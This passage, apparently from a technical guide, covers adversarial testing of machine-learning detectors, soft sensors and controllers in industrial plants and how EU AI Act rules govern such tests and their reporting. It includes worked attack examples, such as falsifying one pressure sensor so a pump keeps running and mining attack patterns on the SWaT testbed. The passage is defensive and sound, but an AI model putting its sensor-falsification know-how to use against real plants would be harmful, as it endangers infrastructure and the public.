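The gas-pipeline dataset has the opposite problem, because it repeats its 35 types of attack many times. Researchers usually shuffle the records and use 80% for training, so a detector has trained on thousands of similar attacks before it is tested. Wolsing and colleagues found that a random forest caught 98.7% of attacks with all 48,049 attack records in its training data, but only about 44% with 5,000. A real plant would have far fewer attack records, since collecting them requires attacking the plant.

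The number of examples the random forest needed also depended heavily on the type of attack. Three were enough for it to recognise an attack that used a command never seen in normal operation. For an attack that manipulated reported sensor readings, the kind that matters most for adversarial testing, detection kept rising roughly in line with the number of examples. If a plant trains such a detector on a handful of attacks, it may miss most falsified readings even when the intruder makes no effort to hide them.

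### 36 attacks by hand, 117,960 by machine

One response to the shortage of attacks is to generate them automatically. In *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) started with the recording of SWaT's 36 attacks, which experts had designed by hand. They reduced 15 of the plant's signals to two values each, such as a pump being on or off, and searched for states that occur together. This technique, association rule mining, is best known for finding products that shoppers buy together.

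The search produced 835,020 patterns. Most described normal operation, because the rest of the plant runs as usual while an intruder attacks one tank. The researchers removed 717,060 patterns that matched rules mined from normal data and kept 117,960. Of these, 3,026 (2.6%) also occurred in the normal records from 2015.

The researchers then ran 24 of the patterns on the working testbed. Nineteen had a physical effect, such as a rising tank level or an overdose of chemicals. Two had no visible effect, and three described what the plant was already doing. The 19 physically confirmed attacks are 0.016% of the 117,960.

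Of the 24 patterns, 20 involve six or fewer devices, while patterns with about eight devices are the most numerous, so the 24 may not be representative. If they were, between about 60% and 90% of all the patterns would have some effect. The three false attacks are more than expected from the check against old records. If only 2.6% of the patterns were normal operation, a random sample of 24 would contain three or more only about 2% of the time. The records probably missed part of the plant's normal behaviour, the same weakness that causes false alarms in detectors.

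Even the 19 need some qualification:

- Two of them contain exactly the same six states and differ only in which state counts as the result of the others, so they are arguably one attack.
- Eight worked only after the researchers had first set other pumps or valves, because interlocks (rules in the controllers that block unsafe combinations) would otherwise have prevented them. An intruder would have to take the same extra steps.
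- Most of the effects were trends rather than damage. Umer and colleagues write in one place that a pattern made a tank overflow, and in their results only that it could have.

Relying on SWaT's 36 original attacks probably makes detectors look too strong, but by much less than the ratio of 117,960 mined patterns to 36 suggests. Every mined combination already occurred somewhere in the recording of those attacks. The patterns also don't specify the timing or size of the falsifications, and the study did not test whether a detector would notice them. A tester can use the patterns as a list of candidates, keep those that would cause a failure named in the threat model, and try them in a simulator first.

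### The missing comparison

The best evidence would come from testing the same model under the same attack in both a laboratory and a working plant. A limited search found no such published study. The 2026 evaluation of detectors at a deployable alarm budget covers a simulator and a real plant, but unless the simulator models that plant, differences in the results could come from the industrial processes rather than from the change between simulation and a real plant. Wolsing and colleagues write that detectors fall short of their promised performance in real deployments, but they cite other work for this claim and ran their own experiments on datasets.

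Some papers use "deployment" for something much less demanding than use in a running plant. In *Ti-iLSTM* (2026), "deployment validation" means testing a SWaT-trained detector on the WADI dataset without retraining it. This is harder than testing only on SWaT, but WADI is also a testbed, and an extension of SWaT.

The test may also contain a labelling error. *Ti-iLSTM* lists 162,824 attack records in WADI. According to Naito and colleagues, WADI's test period has 172,801 records, of which 5.77% are anomalous, so about 162,830 are normal. The numbers are so close that the *Ti-iLSTM* researchers may have labelled the normal records as attacks. A buyer who sees "validated in deployment" in a sales document should ask which plant it was, how long the trial lasted and who labelled the data.

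### Detectors in the literature, controllers in the law

Much of the published evidence concerns intrusion detectors, which the AI Act may not cover. Lamberts and colleagues counted 130 new ones in 2021. Most of them need no adversarial test under the Act, because its critical-infrastructure rules exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. Soft sensors that feed a controller, learned controllers and vision models that guard a robot are much more likely to be classed as high-risk. A comparable count of studies on these systems is hard to find, so the view that they are studied less is only an impression.

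Recorded data make detectors convenient to study, but researchers tend to separate security from safety. For example, Lamberts and colleagues left fault detectors out of their survey because faults come from wear and mistakes rather than attacks.

A model's legal classification depends on its purpose, and the same design can serve different purposes. An autoencoder that monitors a boiler's temperatures and pressures would usually fall outside the critical-infrastructure rules if it were sold to detect intruders, but would probably be high-risk if it were sold to support shutdown decisions. In the second case, the research on detectors is directly useful to the provider.

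The methods used to test detectors apply to controllers and soft sensors better than the results do. A tester can reuse the search for a harmful falsification, the constraints on it and the signs of a weak attack. But the finding that ten of fourteen detectors caught almost nothing under CorrShift isn't evidence that a pressure estimate will fail. A detector fails when its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold, whereas a pressure estimate fails when its error is large enough to matter physically. The provider of a controller or soft sensor therefore has to produce most of the evidence itself.

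### Five steps towards the plant

A tester can narrow the gap in stages, each using more of the real plant than the last. The cost column lists the largest expense, because the amounts depend on the plant.

| Step | What it adds | Main risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of plant records | Real noise, drift and maintenance | Leaked records help an intruder | Cleaning and labelling data |
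| Simulator | The plant's response, under attacks of any severity | Wrong conclusions from an inaccurate model | Building and calibrating the model |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Real controllers, cycle times and messages | Attack software spreads beyond the test bench | Duplicate hardware and specialists |
| Factory acceptance test | The system the customer will receive | Test settings remain in the product | Delayed delivery |
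| Parallel operation without control authority | Months of live conditions | The extra connection disturbs the plant | Staff time over a long period |

Replay works like the detector tests described earlier, but uses the plant's own records. A year of records includes seasonal changes, repairs and sensor replacements that SWaT lacks. Many data historians save space by storing a value only when it has changed by more than a set amount, so the records can be smoother than the live readings, and a replay then underestimates false alarms. As with any recorded data, a replay can't show how the process would respond to an attack.

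A simulator supplies the missing response, but only as accurately as it imitates the plant. Malikussaid and Sutiyo warn that a digital twin, a detailed simulation kept in step with a particular plant, becomes less accurate as equipment wears or engineers reconfigure the process, and that an attacker can exploit the mismatch. The tester can check the simulator's accuracy by feeding it recorded commands and comparing the pressures it produces with the recorded ones. If they typically differ by 0.3 bar, a simulated peak of 9.3 bar doesn't prove that the real pressure would stay below the 9.5 bar at which the relief valve opens.

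A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real controller to the simulated process. It can show that an attack that works in software fails in practice because the controller rejects late messages. It can also reveal new failures, such as the model sometimes missing the controller's deadline. The test bench should have its own network, because a program written to attack this type of controller will work equally well on the ones in service.

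In a factory acceptance test, the customer watches the maker test the finished control system before it ships. By this stage the alarm limits, gateways and trip logic should be in their final form, and there is no live process to endanger. The purchase contract should name the attacks and the failure criteria, because a maker who first hears of them on the day of the test will reasonably object to paying for the delay. The field sensors and their cables are added later, so an attack that depends on them needs a further check on site.

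In parallel operation, often called shadow mode, the model receives live readings and the tester records its outputs while the existing controller keeps running the plant. This is the best way to measure false alarms. By the formula used for SWaT's seven days, a detector must run for three months without a false alarm before the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below one a month.

The tester can also attack the model in shadow mode by falsifying a copy of the readings that goes only to the model. The copy must have no route back to the controller, which can be ensured with a barrier such as a data diode, which passes data in only one direction. The tester can then carry out a realistic attack on live data with little danger to the plant.

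In shadow mode, as in replay, the learned controller's commands don't affect the plant. If it would have opened a valve and the existing controller kept it closed, the next reading reflects the closed valve. Months of good shadow results therefore don't show how the learned controller would behave under an attack in closed loop, and testing that still requires a simulator, even late in the project. When the operator hands over control, the learned controller can start with a narrow range of permitted commands, which the operator can widen with experience.

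### Why testers seldom attack a live plant

Testing an attack on a running plant is risky because the attack might work. Even on SWaT, which treats about 19 litres of water a minute, Umer and colleagues limited each run to between two and seven minutes, partly to avoid a major fault. In one run, the water in a tank kept rising after the researchers ended the attack, and it passed 1,000 mm although the permitted maximum was 800 mm. In a chemical reactor, effects that continue after an attack ends could leave no safe way to stop the test.

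A live test also needs permission from people who don't normally approve software tests. The operator must agree, since unauthorised interference with a control system is a crime in most countries. Insurers, safety regulators and customers who depend on the supply may also set conditions. Industrial equipment can stay in use for up to 30 years, so a part that breaks during the test may be hard to replace.

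A live test may be less informative than it looks, because safety restricts it to mild attacks. A plant that withstands a falsification of 0.2 bar for two minutes may not withstand one of 1.5 bar for an hour. Most severe cases are better tested in a simulator, with live runs used to check whether the simulator is accurate.

Some live tests are still reasonable. Before a new plant starts production, its operators often run it with water instead of the hazardous product, so the tester can falsify readings at much lower risk. In an existing plant, the tester can push the model's estimate in the harmless direction. At the pump station, raising the estimate stops the pump early, which is harmless at night when demand is low and no fire crew needs the main. This confirms that falsified readings reach the model and that the controller acts on them, without raising the pressure. It doesn't prove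 that lowering the estimate would work equally well, because a neural network can respond differently to a reading that is too low. A technician should watch an independent gauge and be able to restore the true readings with one switch.

### Real-world testing under the Omnibus

The AI Act largely exempts laboratory tests before a product's release but regulates tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 lets a provider test a high-risk system outside the laboratory before it goes on sale or into service, without first completing the procedures required for a finished product. In the 2024 version, the article covered only the uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure. It therefore already covered a neural network that estimates pressure for a designated water company, but usually not an AI system in a pressure vessel at a chemical plant.

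With the Omnibus, the European Union extended Article 60 to products under Section A of Annex I, such as pressure equipment. The provider may run the test alone or together with the company that will use the system. For plant AI, the provider will usually need such a partner, because it rarely owns a plant.

Machinery now belongs to Section B, so the vision model that guards a robot cell comes under a new Article 60a. That article lets each Member State decide whether to allow tests, and a state that allows them must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before putting it into effect. A provider in one country could therefore test a robot's safety camera in a customer's factory while a competitor across the border has to wait.

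Each framework must require a testing plan agreed between the provider and the authority, set out who is accountable, and ensure a high level of protection for health and safety. The stated purpose of the tests is to verify conformity with Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, even though Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery.

Under Article 60 of the 2024 Act, a test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more, so a trial that has to cover both summer and winter will probably need the extension. Participants, who could include workers near a robot, must give informed consent. Qualified staff must supervise the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Article 60a carries over most of these conditions but not the one about reversing or disregarding outputs. A national framework for machinery should add that condition, or an equivalent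 such as a separate emergency stop, because machinery can cause permanent injuries.

The Omnibus also requires each Member State to have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for developing and testing new AI, running by 2 August 2027. A sandbox may include real-world tests, and the plan for those tests becomes part of the sandbox plan. The main benefit for a provider unsure whether a planned attack is acceptable is that it can settle the question with the authority beforehand.

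It isn't clear whether shadow mode counts as real-world testing. The model runs on live data in a real plant, but its output changes nothing, so a provider could argue that it isn't yet being used for its intended purpose. Including the shadow phase in the testing plan is safer, particularly if the model will later have some control in the same trial.

Neither article mentions adversarial attacks, and neither replaces the operator's consent or the safety rules that already apply to the plant. The testing plan should therefore state the perturbation budget, which protection stays on and who can stop the test. The provider remains liable under ordinary liability law for damage during the test. Most providers will probably use the wider rules for shadow mode and mild falsifications, and keep severe attacks in the simulator.

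## Reporting the result

Under Annex IV of the AI Act, the technical documentation of a high-risk system must include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the robustness metrics, the test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must complete this file before the system goes on sale or into service and keep it for ten years afterwards. An inspector may open it long after the testers have left the company, so the report has to make sense without them. Machine makers follow a separate list in the Machinery Regulation, also called Annex IV.

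The AI Act prescribes no format for an adversarial test, and its terminology can lead testers to put the results in the wrong chapter. Machine-learning engineers use "adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to deliberate manipulation. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act uses "robustness" for resilience to unintentional faults and treats deliberate manipulation as cybersecurity. Annex IV has separate entries for the two. The tester can put the results under cybersecurity and add a cross-reference under robustness.

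The operator normally gets the instructions for use instead of the full file. Under Article 13, these must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the operator can expect. A sensible summary gives the threat model, the perturbation budget and the results, but leaves out the falsified readings because an intruder could replay them.

### What another team needs to know

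The report should identify the exact system tested, so that another team can repeat the test and reach the same result. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act's duties apply to whole AI systems, while most research concerns models alone. The report should therefore say whether the tester attacked the model alone or the model with its filters, plausibility checks and alarm limits, and give the version of each.

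The report should state the threat model, the attack budget in physical units, and every setting of the attack program. The published settings of FEVA-ICS, for example, are incomplete, so readers can't judge its attacks.

Settings are easier to preserve in files than in prose. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Meyers, 2025), presents a program called deckard for this purpose. The experimenter declares the experiment in advance, and others can rerun and audit it. A plant tester could get much of the benefit by archiving the configuration files, random seeds and raw logs with the signed report.

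The effort spent on each attack matters most when the attack fails, because withstanding 50 queries is much weaker evidence of a detector's robustness than withstanding five million. Testers should report the number of queries, search steps and restarts, the computing time, the working days, and why they stopped. They should also include the failed attempts, so that the next team knows which approaches have been tried and doesn't repeat them.

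The tester should record and date the failure criterion before the first attack, so that readers can rule out a change made after the results were in. Performance on clean data must be measured on the same version, and at the same alarm threshold, as in the attack tests. Otherwise a maker could report accuracy from a sensitive setting and robustness from a less sensitive one.

Separating results by operating mode can change the conclusion. Suppose a tester attacks a model in 1,000 plant states, 900 from steady operation and 100 from start-up. The attack succeeds in none of the steady states and 25 of the start-up states. The overall success rate is 2.5%, but an intruder who waits for a start-up would succeed in 25% of those states.

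Finally, the report should list what the tester did not try and why. If a buyer reads that there was no poisoning test because the supplier refused access to the training data, the buyer knows what to ask for. If the report doesn't mention poisoning, the buyer can't tell whether the test went well, went badly or never took place.

### Five measures and how they mislead

The attack success rate is the share of attempted manipulations that produce the defined failure. The tester should count only cases where the model was right on the true readings, because ordinary mistakes would otherwise count as successful attacks. If the 1,000 states above were a random sample, 25 successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 3.7%. This interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that a better attack would have succeeded more often.

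The smallest successful manipulation is the least change to the readings that causes the failure. An attack on a neural network finds only an upper limit on this value, since the search may have missed a smaller change that also works. The report should give the smallest value found for each operating mode, because an average would be misleading. If half of the plant states need a falsification of 0.3 bar and half need 3 bar, the average is 1.65 bar, but an intruder who waits for a vulnerable state needs only 0.3 bar. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang et al., 2021) also warns against averaging worst-case results over a whole model.

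The physical excursion is how far the true process value goes beyond its safe limit, and for how long. The report should give this result for the closed-loop runs both with and without the independent protection. For attacks that stay below the alarm threshold, it should also include Urbina and colleagues' curve of damage against false alarms.

Time to detection is the time from the first falsified reading to the first alarm. It is useful only when compared with the time to damage. In the tank example, the CUSUM detector raised the alarm after 40 seconds and the water reached the rim after 500, which left 460 seconds to react. The statistics must also include attacks that never set off an alarm. If three of ten attacks trigger an alarm, after 20, 30 and 40 seconds, an average of 30 seconds would leave out the seven that went undetected.

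The certified share is the percentage of cases for which a verifier has proved that no manipulation within the budget causes the failure. Together with the attack success rate, it limits what the true answer can be:

attack success rate ≤ true share of vulnerable cases ≤ 1 − certified share

Suppose a verifier certifies 880 of the 1,000 states and the attack breaks 25, leaving 95 unresolved. The true share of vulnerable states is then between 2.5% and 12%. Reporting only one of these figures would make the system look either more or less robust than the evidence supports. These bounds are valid only if both methods use the same states, budget and failure criterion.

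### The pressure finding as a report entry

In the invented pump station, an intruder who lowers the first sensor's reading by just over 1.25 bar keeps the pump running at a true pressure of 8.5 bar. A report entry for this finding could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Pressure estimator 1.0 with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1; stop limit 8.0 bar; file fingerprint attached |
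| Threat model | Intruder controls one sensor link and knows the weights and the limit, but can't reach the relief valve |
| Budget | One sensor, constant change of up to 3 bar, reading stays between 0 and 10 bar |
| Failure criterion | Estimate below 8.0 bar at a true pressure of 8.5 bar |
| Operating mode | Steady supply |
| Clean result | Estimate 8.5 bar, pump stops |
| Attack and effort | Exact calculation for each sensor, then one trial per sensor; two hours |
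| Finding | Pump keeps running if sensor 1 reads low by just over 1.25 bar, sensor 2 by just over 1.67 bar or sensor 3 by just over 2.5 bar |
| Failed attempt | Sensor 4 low by the full 3 bar: estimate 8.2 bar, pump stops |
| Time to detection | The 0.6 bar comparison alarm sounds at the first false reading in each successful attack, but doesn't stop the pump |
| Physical excursion | Not measured; requires a closed-loop test |
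| Not tested | Start-up, several sensors at once, slow drift, poisoned records, estimates pushed too high |
| Responsible | Name, date and signature |

The word "robust" isn't in the entry, and readers don't need it. An engineer reading the entry might propose letting the comparison alarm stop the pump. That would defeat all three attacks, but it would also let the same intruder stop the pump at will, on a main that also supplies fire hydrants.

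### Why these figures are not a safety integrity level

Plant engineers are used to expressing the reliability of a safety function as one of the four safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, the basic standard on functional safety. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the level depends on the average probability that the function fails dangerously when the plant needs it. For functions that act more often or continuously, the level depends on the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

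| Level | Dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An attack success rate of 2.5% falls numerically within the band for SIL 1, so a hurried reader might conclude that the model qualifies.

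Testing can support a claim about failure probability if the tests resemble real demands. Suppose a shutdown function works in 300 independent, randomly chosen demands. If its true failure probability were 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can so be 95% confident that the probability is below about 1 in 100, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 demands without a failure.

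An attacker looks for a combination of false readings that all 300 demands may have missed, rather than drawing demands at random. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats finding failures and estimating their probability as separate problems.

Repetition also favours the attacker. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 2.5%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

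1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

and 28 attempts are enough for an even chance. Real attempts are seldom independent. A hundred attempts on the same plant state with the same method may all fail for the same reason, but an intruder who learns from each failure could succeed much sooner. Neither the 2.5% nor the 92% is a probability that somebody will attack the plant and succeed, because that also depends on whether anyone tries and gets in.

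A learned model fits poorly into the SIL calculation even without an attacker. Engineers can measure a failure rate for a valve because it wears out and fails at unpredictable times. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures are systematic, so the same input in the same state always produces the same error. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the established approach is to use more rigorous software development techniques as the required SIL rises. The paper argues that this isn't enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

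Engineers can still calculate a failure probability for a learned detector by treating its inputs as random. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for the object detector in an emergency braking system, while acknowledging that the detector itself is deterministic. The calculation treats misses in successive images as independent. If a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of images, the chance of missing it in three successive images is then 1 in 1,000. But a sticker that hides the obstacle in one image will probably hide it in the next two, in which case the misses aren't independent and the calculation doesn't apply.

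A SIL also applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve. The engineering company ABB describes verification as far more than a quantitative exercise, because it must also cover the function's architecture and its protection against systematic errors. A robustness report can instead state its result in terms of the IEC 62443 security levels, which at least describe attackers. For example, the result could read "withstood the listed attacks of an SL 2 attacker within this budget".

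### A 2023 attempt to derive failure rates from attacks

Some researchers have tried to connect attacks with safety standards anyway. The most direct attempt is a 2023 survey of image classifiers that Meyers wrote with Tommy Löfstedt and Erik Elmroth and later included in his thesis. Ordinary testing takes millions of images or more to show that a model meets a strict safety target, and the maker would have to repeat the test after every change. Attacks produce failures quickly, so the three researchers used them to estimate a worst-case failure rate from 100 images.

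The researchers tested one network that classifies handwritten digits and another that classifies small colour photographs, in hundreds of combinations of attacks and defences. They divided the number of misclassified images by the processing time to get failures per second. Under attack, the rate was roughly 0.1 per second for the digits and 100 for the photographs. They set the limit at 10⁻⁶ per second for any risk of harm and 10⁻⁹ for a danger to life, and concluded that every configuration failed by a wide margin.

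The conclusion depends on two assumptions. One is that attacks simulate the worst that dust, lens flare or a faulty sensor could do, so that the true failure rate can't be higher than the rate under attack. The other is that IEC 61508 requires each component to meet the target without help from an attack detector or any other protection.

The unit used for the failure rate is the weakest part of the argument. The study reports failures per second of computing, while IEC 61508 uses failures per hour of plant operation. A model that misclassifies one image in 1,000 fails once per second if it takes a millisecond per image, but only 0.001 times per second if it takes a full second. Slower hardware would make the model look a thousand times safer even though it made the same errors. The researchers note that faster hardware raises the measured failure rate, but they take this as a sign that the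 problem lies in the models.

The assumed upper limit may also be too low. The researchers concede that their attacks may not be the best possible ones, so a stronger attacker could cause more failures than they measured. For dust and lens flare, the failure rate under attack is probably far too high an estimate, because accidental noise rarely produces the most harmful pattern.

The view that every component must pass on its own is hard to reconcile with the standard. Its definition of functional safety, as quoted in Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*, expressly includes safety systems based on other technology and external means of reducing risk, so a mechanical relief valve counts. The study remains useful as a comparison of attacks and defences, in which no defence helped against every attack. The thesis also claims that no known model is safe by international standards, which is a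 broad conclusion to draw from two networks.

Two later papers replace the failure rate with a survival time, the time an attack needs to succeed. In *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) regard a model as broken if training it takes longer per image than attacking it successfully, much as cryptographers reject a cipher that is easy to crack. They found that deeper networks survived slightly longer, mainly because those networks took longer to respond.

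*Survival of the Cheapest* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem. It compares graphics processors using one model and one attack. The cheapest processor increased survival time by about 20%, but the attack reduced the model to guessing on all three processors, and the model's response time predicted survival about as well as the size of the falsification did. An intruder with a copy of a plant model can prepare the attack for months, so a slower response provides very little protection.

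*Survival of the Cheapest* also offers its method as a substitute for the huge test sets that IEC 61508 would require, citing an average error of 1%. That error measures how well a statistical curve fits the measured attack times, not the uncertainty of a failure rate in service. The safety targets also vary. The paper calls 10⁻¹² failures per second part of the weakest threshold, but this equals 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, within the SIL 4 band. The 2023 limit for a danger to life, 10⁻⁹ per second, equals 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, within the SIL 1 band.

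### Weighting failures by how often they occur

Another line of research starts from the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) combined such a profile with robustness tests, and Dong and colleagues developed the method further. The tester divides the possible inputs into cells and estimates the share of wrong answers in each. The overall probability of an error is then

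sum over all cells of (chance that an input falls in the cell) × (share of wrong answers in the cell)

Suppose a plant spends 95% of its time in steady operation, 4% in start-up and 1% under maintenance, and its model is wrong in 0.01%, 1% and 20% of cases in these modes, respectively. The overall error rate is 0.0095% + 0.04% + 0.2%, or about 0.25%. This is a sound estimate for accidental errors, and much closer than an attack success rate to the kind of measure needed for a safety integrity level (SIL).

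Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers waste effort on failures the system will rarely meet in operation. They are right about accidents, but an intruder can wait for maintenance, when the model is wrong in 20% of cases, or create the rare input on purpose. A compliance report should therefore give the weighted average for accidental errors and, separately, the result in the worst operating mode for attacks.

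### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

Whoever has to accept the report will want to know whether the plant is safe, which a robustness figure alone can't show. An assurance case can show this through a written argument that supports a claim about the whole system with narrower claims, each based on evidence. Dong and colleagues use established hazard analysis to turn a safety target for the system into requirements for the model. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes AMLAS, a set of ready-made argument patterns for autonomous systems.

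For the pump station, the top claim could be that an intruder on one sensor link can't burst the main. The argument might run as follows:

1. The intruder can keep the pump running at 8.5 bar. The report entry proves this, and the case concedes it.
2. The relief valve opens at 9.5 bar and can discharge the pump's full flow. The evidence is a hydraulic calculation and the records of regular valve tests.
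3. The intruder can't disable the valve or delay its opening. The evidence is a site inspection showing that the valve is mechanical and has no connection to the network or to the four sensors.
4. The main withstands the highest pressure that can occur while the valve is open. The evidence is the pipe's pressure rating and a closed-loop test.

This argument still holds even though it includes a failed robustness test. If the site inspection found that an electronic valve took its reading from sensor 1, the third claim would no longer hold and the finding in the report entry would become urgent.

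The safety case should assume that the attack on the model eventually succeeds, because an intruder can repeat it until it works. Suppose the attack succeeds in 2.5% of attempts and the valve fails to open in 1% of demands. The chance that a successful attack meets a failed valve is then 1%. Multiplying the two rates would give 0.025%, which understates that chance by a factor of forty.

An attacker can also change how often the plant needs the valve, as with the float switch on the tank. If the attacker can force the valve to open every week, it no longer belongs in the low-demand column of the SIL table, and its old failure probability is the wrong measure. A more robust model helps because each attack it withstands means one fewer demand on the valve.

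The case for the burst main doesn't cover an intruder who stops the pump and cuts off water to the fire hydrants. This hazard needs its own claim, perhaps that staff can start the pump by hand within five minutes, with drill records as evidence. If nobody has run a drill, the assurance case should list the hazard as open.

Conditions can change after a safety case is complete, and some researchers want to update the argument while the system runs. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that compares live data with the training data. When the two diverge, the monitor lowers the confidence assigned to the model, and a probabilistic model of the whole system recalculates the risk. The paper applies this to vehicles driving in a platoon. In a plant, the monitor could warn the operator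 that a robustness result no longer fits current conditions. An intruder who keeps the falsified readings close to the training data might evade the monitor too, so a safety case that relies on it needs an adversarial test of the monitor.

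## Standards, certification and retesting

For much of the AI in European plants, the company that made the system also assesses its test report, and the most relevant standards for that assessment are still drafts.

### Who judges the evidence

Providers of AI for critical infrastructure normally use internal control, the procedure in Annex VI of the AI Act. The provider checks its own quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs the EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. No outsider has to review the adversarial test before the provider does this. A market-surveillance authority can demand the documentation later, but will probably do so only after a complaint or an accident.

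The same company therefore decides what kind of attacker to assume, runs the attack and judges the result. The easiest way to pass is to assume a weak attacker, so an outside reviewer should check the threat model first. An operator can require this review in the tender, for instance by specifying that its own security staff will approve the threat model before the test and repeat a few attacks afterwards.

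Makers of pressure equipment and other products in Section A of Annex I follow the assessment procedure in their product's own law. The European Union's Omnibus made the AI requirements and an assessment of the provider's quality management system part of that procedure. Where the procedure involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has authorised to assess products, Annex VII of the AI Act allows that body to get full access to the training and test data and to demand further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run adequate ones itself.

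The body gets the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after exhausting every other reasonable way of checking conformity, so its own tests will usually be black-box. If the maker also submits only black-box results, the procedure may end without anyone having run the more demanding white-box test. It would be better for the maker to run that test and put the results in the file.

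Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer can still avoid third-party assessment by following its product law's harmonised standards, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts) for every requirement in Articles 8 to 15. No manufacturer can meet that condition until such standards or specifications exist for cybersecurity and robustness.

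### Finding a notified body

The Omnibus also introduced codes that show what a notified body may assess. Some are for product laws, such as AIP 0107 for pressure equipment, and others are for types of AI. A soft sensor that reads tables of measurements would probably need AIH 0201, for structured data, while a model that reads vibration would need AIH 0202, for signals. There is no code for adversarial testing, so a maker should ask the body which attacks it has run and on what kind of model.

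Critical infrastructure has no code either, because internal control involves no notified body. If a supplier offers a notified body's AI Act certificate for a model like the pump station's pressure estimator, the buyer should ask which product law the body issued it under.

A body already notified under a Section A law may temporarily assess high-risk AI without a separate designation under the AI Act, if its earlier notification covered certain requirements on independence and competence. According to a recital of the Omnibus, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

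The transition ends six months before the duties for Section A products start on 2 August 2028, so it mainly helps makers who want an early assessment. Anyone who waits until the spring of 2028 may need a body with full designation. It isn't clear whether a pending application would be enough, because the article gives only the deadline for applying and the 18-month limit appears only in the recital. A maker planning a late assessment should ask its notified body about this well in advance.

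### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Under the Machinery Regulation, whether a safety component needs assessment by an outside body can depend on whether it has "self-evolving behaviour". There are reasonable arguments for and against applying that term to a model that its maker freezes after training.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the maker of a frozen model. If the weights stay fixed, the same image gives the same result throughout the machine's life. The Regulation's risk assessment rules also support this reading, because they require the maker to consider hazards that could arise as such behaviour evolves during the machine's life. This suggests that the legislators had in mind systems that change after sale.

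The opposing argument rests on the legislators' reasons for wanting an outside body. The recitals mention dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning. Freezing the weights doesn't stop somebody from using a printed pattern to hide a worker from the network. It may even help an attacker, who can prepare for months against an unchanging model.

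The wording seems too clear to read more broadly, so a court would probably side with the maker, even though safety reasons favour the opposite reading. Some cases lie in between. A camera that keeps its weights but recalibrates its detection threshold every night partly changes its own behaviour. If the maker retrains the model every quarter and sends it out as an update, the machine's behaviour changes, but the maker, not the machine, makes the change.

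The dispute matters less for a camera that guards a robot, because devices that detect people are on a separate list in the Regulation. Their makers may avoid assessment by an outside body only if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A maker that can't find such a standard for a learned vision model needs the outside assessment anyway.

The answer matters more for a component on neither list, because the AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation cover only high-risk systems. A frozen model that doesn't need the outside assessment could therefore also be exempt from the new requirements on attackers, and only the general rule on malicious attempts would apply.

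### The draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282

Among European standards and drafts, prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), deals most directly with adversarial tests. It comes from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations. The "prEN" prefix marks a draft, and the cover warns that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard. Until the final version is published, a supplier that advertises compliance with "EN 18282" is citing a standard that doesn't exist.

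The draft is meant to support Article 15(5). It covers measures against data poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, model flaws and "model poisoning", in which the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component. The measures have to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack. The draft does not cover conventional network security, so a maker needs other standards for tasks such as encrypting the link from a pressure sensor. A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), covers risk management.

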